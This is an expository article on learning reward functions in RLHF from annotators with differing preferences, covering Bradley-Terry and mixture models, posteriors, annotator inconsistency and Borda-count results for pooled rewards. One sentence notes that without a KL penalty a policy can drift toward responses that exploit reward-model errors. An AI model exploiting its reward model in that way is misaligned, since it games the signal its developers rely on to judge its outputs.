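# Learning reward functions from annotators with differing preferences: mixtures, multimodal posteriors and the limits of Gaussian approximations

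## What is learned from annotators' comparisons, and what can be multimodal about it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. The people who supply these judgements, called annotators, typically see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A statistical procedure turns many such choices into a reward function, which gives each response a number, with higher numbers for more preferred responses. Developers then train the language model further to produce responses with high numbers. Roboticists use the same approach for physical behaviour, with recordings of a robot's movements in place of text.

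Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are popular because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. They also point out that the usual procedure assumes every annotator has the same preferences, so it doesn't matter who made which comparison. In practice, annotators work under different instructions, time pressures and cultural assumptions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable people may disagree about the same pair.

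Suppose that responses differ only in their level of detail $d$, and that each annotator's reward function is $r = w \times d$. One group of annotators wants more detail ($w = +3$) and the other wants less ($w = -3$). The two groups supply equal numbers of choices unless stated otherwise. The learner sees the responses and the choices but not which group an annotator belongs to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information, such as group membership here, that affects annotators' choices but is not available to the reward model.

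### From comparisons to a reward function

The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the reward gap between two responses into the probability that an annotator picks the first. Equal rewards give 50%, and a wider gap makes the choice more predictable. If A has one unit more detail than B, the reward gap is $+3$ for annotators who want detail and $-3$ for those who want brevity. The first group therefore picks A about 95% of the time ($\sigma(3) \approx 0.953$), and the second picks it about 5% of the time ($\sigma(-3) \approx 0.047$). If A has only half a unit more detail, the first group picks it about 82% of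 the time.

The formula depends only on the difference between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can show how good a response is in absolute terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device.

To fit a reward function, developers look for the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. If $x_i$ is the prompt in comparison $i$, $y_i^{+}$ the response that the annotator chose and $y_i^{-}$ the one they rejected, the log-likelihood of a dataset of $n$ comparisons is

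$$\log L(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big).$$

Suppose annotators who all want detail make 100 comparisons, each between responses one unit apart, and favour the fuller response in 95 of them. The log-likelihood is then $95 \log \sigma(w) + 5 \log \sigma(-w)$. It is about $-36.3$ at $w = 1$, $-19.9$ at $w = 3$ and $-25.7$ at $w = 5$, and it peaks at $w = \log(95/5) \approx 2.94$, close to the true weight. Without the five dissenting answers, the likelihood would keep rising as $w$ grew, and no finite $w$ would maximise it.

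When the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in this example, learning it from comparisons is logistic regression on feature differences. Large reward models use the same method with features that a neural network has learned. According to Liu and colleagues, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its final output layer with a component that outputs a single number, and train the resulting model on minibatches of comparisons.

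The fitted reward then becomes the target for training the language model, which this literature calls the policy and writes $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual objective, averaged over prompts, is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

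The second term penalises distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it the policy can drift towards responses that exploit errors in the reward model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, is a common way to pursue this objective. The exact optimum has a simple form:

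$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\tau}.$$

Suppose two responses differ by one unit of detail and the reference model is equally likely to give either. With $\tau = 1$, a reward with weight $+3$ makes the more detailed response about 20 times as likely as the other. Halving $\tau$ raises the ratio to about 400. At the same $\tau$, a weight of $-3$ favours the less detailed response by the same ratio. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, uses this closed form to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. But it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it has the same difficulty when annotators want different things.

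### Rankings and mixtures

Annotators can also put several responses in order. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. For $K$ responses in ranked order,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}.$$

With two items, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, and, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes, adding a constant to every reward likewise leaves the probabilities unchanged. Given three responses with detail levels 0, 1 and 2, an annotator with weight $+3$ ranks the most detailed first with probability $e^6/(e^6 + e^3 + 1) \approx 0.950$, and then prefers the middle one to the least detailed with probability 0.953. The full order from most to least detail therefore has probability 0.905. For an annotator with weight $-3$, that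 order has probability of about one in 9,000.

Both formulas so far contain a single reward function. A mixture contains several, and each answer comes from one of them without any record of which:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \, P(\text{answer} \mid r_m), \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m = 1.$$

Each reward function $r_m$ is a component, and its mixing weight $\alpha_m$ is the share of answers that come from it. The term on the right can be a Bradley-Terry or a Plackett-Luce probability. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses the Plackett-Luce version for a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is the usual place for fruit but is full, so other fruit may fall. The top shelf has some room but holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys. People rank the options differently,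 and the robot does not know whose ranking it has received.

One person's answers can come from more than one component, so components are not necessarily groups of people. Myers and colleagues give the example of a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry. The mixing weights are therefore shares of answers rather than shares of people. These shares can also depend on the question. *MiCRo* (2025) uses a mixture of Bradley-Terry models whose mixing weights vary with the prompt, which would suit annotators who mostly want detail in a medical explanation and brevity in small talk.

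For the two groups in the example, with equal mixing weights, the probability that an answer favours a response with one more unit of detail is $0.5 \times 0.953 + 0.5 \times 0.047 = 0.5$. Annotators with no opinion about detail would give the same probability. If the group that wants detail supplied 70% of the answers, the probability would be 68%. Even with equal groups, rankings of the three responses differ from those of indifferent annotators, because the two extreme orders take about 45% each and the other four share the rest.

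### Prior, posterior and mode

Maximum likelihood returns one best reward function and gives no indication of how many others would have done nearly as well. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all the candidates. The distribution before any data is the prior. The distribution after the data is the posterior, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, writes the update one answer at a time: the belief $b_i$ after answer $q_i$ satisfies

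$$b_i(w) \propto P(q_i \mid w)\, b_{i-1}(w).$$

Suppose that a learner considers three possible weights for a single annotator, $-3$, $0$ and $+3$, and starts with probability one half on $0$ and one quarter on each of the others. The annotator picks the fuller of two responses one unit apart, then does the same with a second pair. After the first answer, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.012, 0.25 and 0.238. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives the posterior, which serves as the prior for the second answer.

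| Weight | Prior | Probability of picking the fuller response | Posterior after one answer | Posterior after two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 25% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| +3 | 25% | 95% | 48% | 64% |

The mode is the value with the highest probability. After the first answer it is still $0$, by a narrow margin, and after the second it is $+3$. When the weight can take any value, the posterior is a curve, and each of its peaks is a mode. A distribution with one peak is unimodal, and one with several is multimodal.

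Bıyık notes that Bayesian learning, which keeps the whole posterior, becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows. This limits it to simple reward functions, while the usual training of a neural network yields only a point estimate. Many methods use something between the two, such as the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on one peak of the posterior. For a mixture, the posterior is a joint distribution over the parameters of every component and the mixing weights. Myers and colleagues start from a Gaussian prior on each component's feature weights and a uniform prior on the mixing weights.

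### Three distributions that can have two peaks

In this literature, "multimodal" has its statistical meaning of having more than one peak, and doesn't refer to models that handle images or sound as well as text. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) clarify this in a footnote to *Diffusion Reward Models*. The word causes a more persistent confusion because researchers apply it to different distributions, and two peaks mean something different in each.

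The population distribution describes how reward functions vary from one annotator to another. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) represents each type of person by a vector of reward weights, drawn from an unknown distribution that may be continuous. In the running example this distribution has two spikes, at $+3$ and $-3$. A more realistic version would have two humps around those values. In both cases the peaks reflect real differences between two groups of annotators, so more data can only show them more sharply. A finite mixture is a population distribution with a small number of spikes, and this is the sense of "multimodal" in the title of the paper by Myers and colleagues.

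The posterior describes the learner's remaining uncertainty, so two peaks mean that two explanations of the data are still plausible. For example, a learner whose prior includes both groups starts with half its probability on $+3$ and half on $-3$ for a new annotator. If the annotator chooses the fuller response once, the split becomes 95% and 5%. After a second such choice, it becomes 99.8% and 0.2%. The peak at $-3$ has almost vanished, although the population is as divided as before.

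Conversely, a population with two peaks can produce a posterior with only one. This happens if the learner with three candidate weights from the table assumes that all annotators share one weight. When two annotators pick the fuller response and two pick the shorter one, the posterior puts 97% of its probability on a weight of $0$, which no annotator holds. Two peaks in a posterior also don't always reflect substantive doubt. In a mixture with two equal components, calling the $+3$ group "component 1" or "component 2" fits the data equally well, so the posterior can have a peak for each labelling.

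The score distribution, which Wang and colleagues set out to learn, is the spread of scores that a model predicts for a single response across annotators or labelling criteria. Two peaks mean that the response divides opinion. With rewards of $w \times d$, a response with one unit of detail scores $+3$ in one group and $-3$ in the other, while a response with no detail scores $0$ in both, so the same population gives two peaks for the first response and one for the second. However, comparisons alone cannot determine which response has two peaks, because they leave an arbitrary constant in each annotator's rewards. Setting the zero point at one unit of detail would instead give two peaks for the response with no detail and one for the other.

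Direct ratings avoid that problem. Wang and colleagues examined HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rate the same response on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the ratings spanned at least two points in 43.49% of examples and formed separated clusters in 28.20%. This is more structure than small variation around an average would suggest, but it is only limited evidence of groups with different preferences. When a response has only a few whole-number ratings, chance alone can leave a gap between them. Clusters can also arise when raters want the same thing but read the rating instructions differently, which Wang and colleagues list among the sources of disagreement.

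A single reward function can also have two peaks, and Bıyık distinguishes this case from a mixture. A driver may prefer both aggressive and timid driving to a hesitant middle course that causes an accident. That driver's reward has two peaks when plotted against assertiveness, but it is still one function with one consistent ranking, such as aggressive first, timid second and the accident last. A mixture is needed when some answers rank aggressive driving first and others rank timid driving first.

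## Is annotator disagreement noise or a difference in preferences?

Opposite rankings alone don't show that annotators want different things, because people who share a reward function also contradict each other. Suppose four annotators all want more detail ($w = +3$) and compare two responses half a unit apart. Each picks the more detailed response 82% of the time, so the four are not unanimous in 55% of such comparisons. If the responses are one unit apart and the annotators are drawn at random from the two equal groups, the four are not unanimous in 87.5% of comparisons, the same share as if none of them had a preference.

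The simplest explanation of a split vote is random error, such as a misread sentence or a wrong click. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for such errors, so one reward function is adequate and more answers make the estimate more precise. Annotators may also share a reward function but apply it more or less carefully, which requires one extra parameter per person.

Annotators with the same preferences can still disagree when a prompt is ambiguous. A request to explain vaccination might come from a child or a medical student, and annotators may guess differently about who is asking. The remedy is to supply the missing information or have the system ask for it. If a mixture were fitted to such votes, its components would represent different interpretations of the prompt.

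Some people have no opinion until someone asks for one, and then form it from whatever comes to mind. Their answers can depend on the wording of the question or the order of the responses, so a model that predicts those answers well has partly learned the effects of wording and order. Only lasting differences in what people want justify giving them separate reward functions.

Even a lasting difference between annotators can count as an error, depending on their job. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who apply the designers' judgement to new cases, those who provide evidence about some fact, and those who have authority to decide the matter as representatives of the public. If a company hires people to apply a policy of brevity, an annotator who keeps choosing the detailed response is wrong. Coyne considers agreement between annotators a fair check on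 their work when they apply a policy or judge facts, but there is no reason to expect agreement when they represent a divided public.

### Annotators who differ only in consistency

Liu and colleagues describe a common model that gives everyone the same reward function and each person a consistency parameter $\beta$:

$$P(A \succ B \mid \beta) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))\big).$$

If $r = 3d$ and two responses are one unit apart, an annotator with $\beta = 1$ picks the fuller response 95% of the time, one with $\beta = 0.2$ picks it 65% of the time, and one with $\beta = 0$ guesses. If half the annotators have $\beta = 1$ and half have $\beta = 0.2$, then 80% of answers favour the fuller response. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit then gives a weight of about 1.4, which is less than half the true value of 3 but has the right sign and ranks the responses correctly. Under this model it also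 makes sense to direct questions to the more consistent annotators, and Liu and colleagues review methods that choose the comparison and the annotator together.

As long as $\beta$ is positive, however, no annotator in the model favours the shorter response in the long run. A negative $\beta$ would reproduce the group that wants brevity, but only because the example has a single feature. If both groups also wanted accuracy, a negative $\beta$ would represent annotators who want short, accurate answers as wanting short, inaccurate ones.

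Liu and colleagues also point out that a single $\beta$ per person cannot represent someone who is reliable on some topics and careless on others. Newer versions let $\beta$ vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background, but they still assume one underlying ranking.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2024) examined individual votes from two datasets to find out why annotators disagree. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, the ratings dataset mentioned earlier, three to five people scored each response in about 12,000 pairs, and the difference between a person's two helpfulness scores gives their preference. The paper counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where everyone recorded a tie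 or only a slight preference.

By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs had diverging votes. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so it understates how much the annotators disagreed.

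Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes to them. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
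| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity here includes how much detail, explanation or illustration people want, so the running example matches the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. Those three causes add up to only 68% in MultiPref, so the 75% figure presumably includes other matters of style, such as format.

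The authors inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts and responses, without asking the annotators. When three of the authors independently labelled the same pairs, their agreement was moderate (kappa just under 0.6). A label of "verbosity" is good evidence that the responses differed in length and that length could have mattered. It is weaker evidence that the annotator who chose the shorter response generally prefers brevity, since establishing that would require more answers from the same person. Underspecified prompts, which account for about a fifth of cases, also need a different remedy from differences in taste.

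### Ties and several acceptable answers

The rate of disagreement depends heavily on how one counts ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas proposed by AI systems, two people gave the same verdict on a pair only 44% of the time, but they favoured opposite ideas only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, only one of them called a tie. The sample was small, and the interval around the 44% runs from 30% to 58%. A questionnaire without a tie option would record some of these near-ties as opposing votes.

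Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that several responses can be acceptable at once. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. The answer is 1957 for people thinking of the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 for those thinking of the formation of Malaysia, which added Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. In their study, 20 Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses and could accept any number of them. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority, and a procedure that keeps a single winner would discard all but one of them.

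The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if every judgement were an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would meet the same criterion. If the criterion is unanimous acceptance, chance would produce 18%, and the study found 21.5%. The participants were clearly willing to accept more than one answer, but these totals are little evidence that they agreed on which ones.

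A person who is content with either a short or a detailed answer has a weight near zero, and a crowd of such people will split their votes even if no groups among them have opposed preferences. Split votes are therefore weaker evidence for a mixture of opposed preferences. But the independence example also gives a reason to keep mixtures, because people who have different events in mind will rank 1957 and 1963 in opposite orders.

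### Answers without a stable preference

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research to raise a more basic objection, that many annotations do not express a genuine preference. They cite Converse (1964), who found that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their answers months earlier. They distinguish genuine preferences from "non-attitudes" (answers people give only to complete the task), preferences that people construct on the spot, and measurement artefacts (such as answers from someone who misunderstood the task).

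Some of the evidence from Ghafouri and colleagues comes from PRISM, for which Kirk and colleagues collected feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, according to Chua and colleagues. In 683 cases, the same person rated almost the same prompt and response twice, and in 20% of these the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from 43,933 pairs with similar prompts but not necessarily similar responses, and people can reasonably give different scores to different answers.

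They then classified 44 exact repeats with large score differences, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, as they acknowledge, these counts cannot measure how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends on their view that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, and they classified all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes.

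Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 71% of annotators' ratings stayed within 15 points, while 17% changed by more than 30. In the pair that asked how to reverse-engineer an app, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the changes cancelled out, and the average ratings were 48 and 49. In the pair that asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 24% changed their rating that much, and the averages were 80 and 65. More annotators would make the average for the app more precise, but would not remove the effect of wording on the ratings for the reactor. It is hard to say how common either pattern is, because there were only three such pairs and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

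Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, and that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They see this as a bias that ordinary noise models would miss. However, their measure starts from the variation in a person's ratings across prompts on one theme. Someone who draws sharper distinctions between prompts could therefore appear inconsistent, and filtering could remove a real, more permissive view.

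A mixture can represent people with no preference using a component whose reward weights are all zero. But it can also devote a component to a wording effect, which a developer might then mistake for a group with its own values. The objection that answers may not reflect stable preferences is strongest against treating components as kinds of people, or adapting a system to them, without first checking that people's answers persist. It is weaker against using several reward functions to describe answers that vary with context. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

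### Asking again

The direct check is to give the same person the same comparison twice. In a small test of this kind in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to rejudge 75 pairs of responses to their own queries. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases, or 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. The other 32% of all cases includes changes to "about the same" as well as reversals. Ignoring ties, someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time would be expected to choose the same response twice in 68% of cases, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

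These participants judged responses to their own queries, so the test has no comparison with other people's votes on the same pairs. That comparison is what separates personal inconsistency from differences between people. Let $p$ be a person's probability of choosing A over B, with mean $m$ and variance $v$ across annotators. If repeated answers are independent given $p$, then

$$P(\text{two people agree}) = m^2 + (1-m)^2,$$

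$$P(\text{one person agrees twice}) = m^2 + (1-m)^2 + 2v.$$

The difference, $2v$, is zero if everyone has the same choice probability. For two responses one unit of detail apart, the running example gives:

| Annotators | Two people agree | Same person agrees twice | How often a person picks the fuller response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have weight +3 | 91% | 91% | 95% |
| Same weight, half with β = 1 and half with β = 0.2 | 68% | 73% | 95% or 65% |
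| No preference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal groups with weights +3 and −3 | 50% | 91% | 95% or 5% |

Only the retest distinguishes the two divided groups from people with no preference. The interval between the tests has to be long enough for people to forget their first answer, or memory will inflate the agreement between their two answers.

If each person compares several different pairs, we can then check whether their preference carries over to new cases. In ten comparisons of responses one unit apart, a member of either group makes at least nine choices in the same direction 92% of the time, compared with 2% for someone with no preference. We can also use these answers to distinguish careless annotators from those with opposing preferences, because a careless person who wants detail still chooses the more detailed response more often than not, while a member of the other group reliably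 chooses the less detailed one.

Opinions formed on the spot need a further test, because someone who considers a different aspect each time can produce the same 50% agreement as someone with no preference. Repeating the question with new wording or with the responses in the opposite order can reveal which cues change the answer. If the prompt is ambiguous, the useful change is to add the missing information and see whether annotators still split. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items to limit the cost, but how many items would be enough is still an open question.

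Some differences would remain after all these repetitions. One annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both would look consistent, and a mixture might give each a separate component. To detect such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or statistical comparisons of how different populations respond to the same items. If the annotators are interpreting the question differently, clearer instructions may remove a disagreement that a mixture would have preserved.

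## What does a single reward function learn when annotators disagree?

When annotators have lasting, opposed preferences, the usual fit still returns one reward function. To see which one, let the group that wants detail ($w = +3$) supply 70% of the answers and the group that wants brevity ($w = -3$) supply 30%, with every comparison between responses one unit of detail apart. The share of answers that favour the fuller response is

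$$0.7\,\sigma(3) + 0.3\,\sigma(-3) \approx 0.681.$$

The likelihood is highest when the model predicts exactly this share, so the fitted weight is $\hat{w} = \log(0.681/0.319) \approx 0.76$, which no annotator has. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the pooled reward as belonging to a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everybody's answers. This user mildly prefers detail but often picks the shorter response, whereas the real annotators have strong preferences and rarely choose against them. The fitted model represents the minority's consistent preference for shorter responses as inconsistency in everyone's choices.

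The error shows up when the gap between responses changes. For two responses two units apart, the pooled reward predicts that 82% of answers will favour the fuller one. The true figure is 70%, because both groups already choose almost deterministically at that distance, and a wider gap does not make the minority favour the fuller response.

| Difference in detail | Answers favouring the fuller response | Prediction with weight 0.76 | Weight fitted to this difference alone |
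|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 59% | 1.04 |
| 1 | 68% | 68% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 70% | 82% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 70% | 95% | 0.21 |

So the pooled weight depends on which pairs the developers asked about. With equal numbers of one-unit and two-unit comparisons, it is 0.49, which predicts rates of 62% for one-unit pairs and 73% for two-unit pairs, while the true rates are 68% and 70%. As the differences shrink towards zero, the fitted weight approaches 1.2, the average of the annotators' weights ($0.7 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 3$). The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, and averaging people's choice probabilities amounts to averaging their rewards only in that region.

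### The pooled reward orders responses by Borda count

The size of the pooled reward is hard to interpret, but its ordering has an exact description. *Distributional Preference Learning* considers a finite set of responses $\mathcal{A}$ and defines the Borda count of a response $a$ as its average win rate,

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of all annotators' answers that favour $a$ over $b$, and a response counts as beating itself half the time. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

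Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that the pooled reward $\hat{r}$ puts responses in the same order as their Borda counts:

$$\hat{r}(a) > \hat{r}(b) \iff \mathrm{BC}(a) > \mathrm{BC}(b).$$

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs that the developers pick uniformly at random, and a learner that can give every response its own score, whatever its features.

The reason is short. At the best fit, nudging any single score up or down cannot improve the likelihood. Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat{r}(a)$ to zero gives

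$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat{r}(a) - \hat{r}(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c).$$

The left side is the predicted number of rivals that $a$ beats, and the right side is the average number that $a$ beats in the data. If one response has a higher fitted score than another, its predicted win rate is higher against every third response and above one half in their direct contest. Its predicted total is therefore higher, and so is its total in the data, because the two totals are equal. If one response never loses, no finite scores maximise the likelihood, but adding a small penalty on large scores gives a finite solution, and the theorem still holds.

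For responses with detail levels 0, 1 and 2, the 70/30 population gives Borda counts of 0.37, 0.50 and 0.63. The pooled reward increases with detail, as the majority prefers, and the minority only reduces its slope, to about 0.54 per unit of detail. If the two groups are the same size, all three counts are 0.50 and the pooled reward is flat.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the derivative condition back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, and extends the ordering result to responses that appear with unequal frequency. As long as the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the pooled reward follows a weighted Borda count, in which comparisons against more frequent responses count more.

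### When this order matches the average reward

An obvious standard for a shared reward function is the average of the annotators' own reward functions. Using it requires the substantial assumption that different people's rewards are on the same scale, but the average is a well-understood target. If annotators gave numerical ratings on such a scale, an ordinary least-squares fit would converge to the average.

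Theorem 3.2 of *Distributional Preference Learning* gives conditions under which the Borda order matches the order by average reward. Each annotator's reward for a response is treated as the average reward plus a personal deviation. The two orders match if the deviations are independent across responses, have the same distribution for every response, and leave some chance that a comparison is close. A response with a higher average is then more likely to be preferred to any given alternative, because the deviations affect all responses in the same way. Ordinary random error, such as normally distributed misjudgement of each response, satisfies these conditions.

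Opposed groups don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. In the 70/30 example, the majority deviates from the average by $+1.8d$ and the minority by $-4.2d$. These deviations grow with the level of detail, and an annotator's deviation on one response determines their deviation on all the others. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and the two orders still agree here because the pooled weight (0.76) and the average weight (1.2) are both positive.

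The average weight and the pooled weight can have opposite signs when the minority cares much more than the majority. If the 70% had a weight of only $+1$, the average weight would be $-0.2$, in favour of brevity. But annotators would still choose the fuller response in 52.6% of one-unit comparisons, so the pooled weight would be about $+0.1$.

The paper's example is a chatbot that helps high-school students in the United States apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content. Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 unit of reward from reading about the grant and 20% gain 9. Mentioning the grant raises the average reward by 1, but 80% of the answers oppose it, so a chatbot trained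 on the pooled reward learns to mention it less. Students who need the information to work out whether they can afford college stop getting it, while the other customers avoid a small inconvenience.

Borda count ignores how strongly annotators hold their preferences. The paper shows that a response's Borda count is its percentile rank in each annotator's ranking of all the responses, averaged over annotators. If a response is already an annotator's favourite, its count therefore stays the same even if that annotator cares ten times more about it. The paper concedes that this can also be a safeguard, because maximising the average reward gives most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

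It would be natural to conclude that the pooled reward simply sides with majorities, but that isn't right either. Proposition 3.3 of the paper uses three responses and annotators who always choose the one they like more:

| Share of annotators | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average reward** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
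| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A has the highest average reward, and 60% of annotators prefer it to both B and C. The pooled reward still ranks B first, because 40% of annotators rank A last and none rank B last.

That result depends on C being in the pool, since A would win if only A and B were available. Under the weighted Borda count, B beats A exactly when C makes up more than a quarter of the responses that annotators see. With one copy of each response, C's share is a third. Adding two paraphrases of A cuts that share to a fifth, and A wins again although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues regard this as a practical problem for language models, which readily produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it, so that groups of similar responses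 don't count several times over. This requires someone to decide which responses count as close.

The assumption that each response can have its own score also matters, because real reward models score all responses with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues that, for a reward linear in fixed features, the fit can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The same parameters have to account for all comparisons, so other comparisons can outweigh a unanimous one if they are numerous or involve large feature differences. This cannot happen when each response has its own score, since a unanimously preferred response always has the higher Borda count. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

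### Why anonymous comparisons cannot always reveal the average

Theorem 3.4 of *Distributional Preference Learning* shows that no deterministic fitting procedure can repair every case like the Pell Grant one without knowing the hidden context behind the comparisons, even if it receives unlimited comparisons. The proof needs only two responses, A and B, and two equally large groups. Everyone's reward for A is 0.

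- In the first population, half the annotators give B a reward of 3 and half give it $-1$. The average is $+1$, so B is better.
- In the second population, half give B a reward of 1 and half give it $-3$. The average is $-1$, so A is better.

If annotators always choose the response they like more, both populations split 50/50. The data are identical, so the procedure must return the same reward function for both populations, and that function is wrong for at least one of them.

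The annotators in the running example are less predictable, and how often they err indicates how strong their preferences are. Someone with a weight of $+3$ picks the fuller of two responses one unit apart 95% of the time, compared with 73% for someone with a weight of $+1$. The two populations in the proof would therefore produce different data, but some other pairs of populations would not. If 70% of annotators have a weight of $+0.82$ and 30% have $-3$, the average weight is $-0.33$ and one-unit comparisons split 50/50. If every sign is reversed, the average becomes $+0.33$ but the comparisons still split 50/50. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this kind of ambiguity would disappear only if choice probabilities rose linearly with the reward difference.

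Gölz and colleagues measure how much average reward this ambiguity can cost. They scale every annotator's rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and let $\beta$ set how predictably people choose, so that someone with a reward difference of $\Delta$ picks the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. When each annotator supplies one comparison, every method faces some population in which the best achievable average reward exceeds the one it obtains by a factor of at least

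$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is 1.08, a modest loss. At $\beta = 5$, where people almost never err when the options differ most in value to them, it is about 2.5. The more deterministic the annotators are, the less we can infer from their choices about how much they care. For the Borda rule, the worst-case factor grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in $\beta$.

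Those figures for the Borda rule apply when training doesn't penalize or limit the model's distance from a reference policy. With the usual penalty or limit, the worst case for RLHF can grow exponentially in $\beta$. If the two responses in each pair are also correlated, there is no bound that depends on $\beta$ alone. These are all worst cases over possible populations, so they don't measure the loss on a typical dataset.

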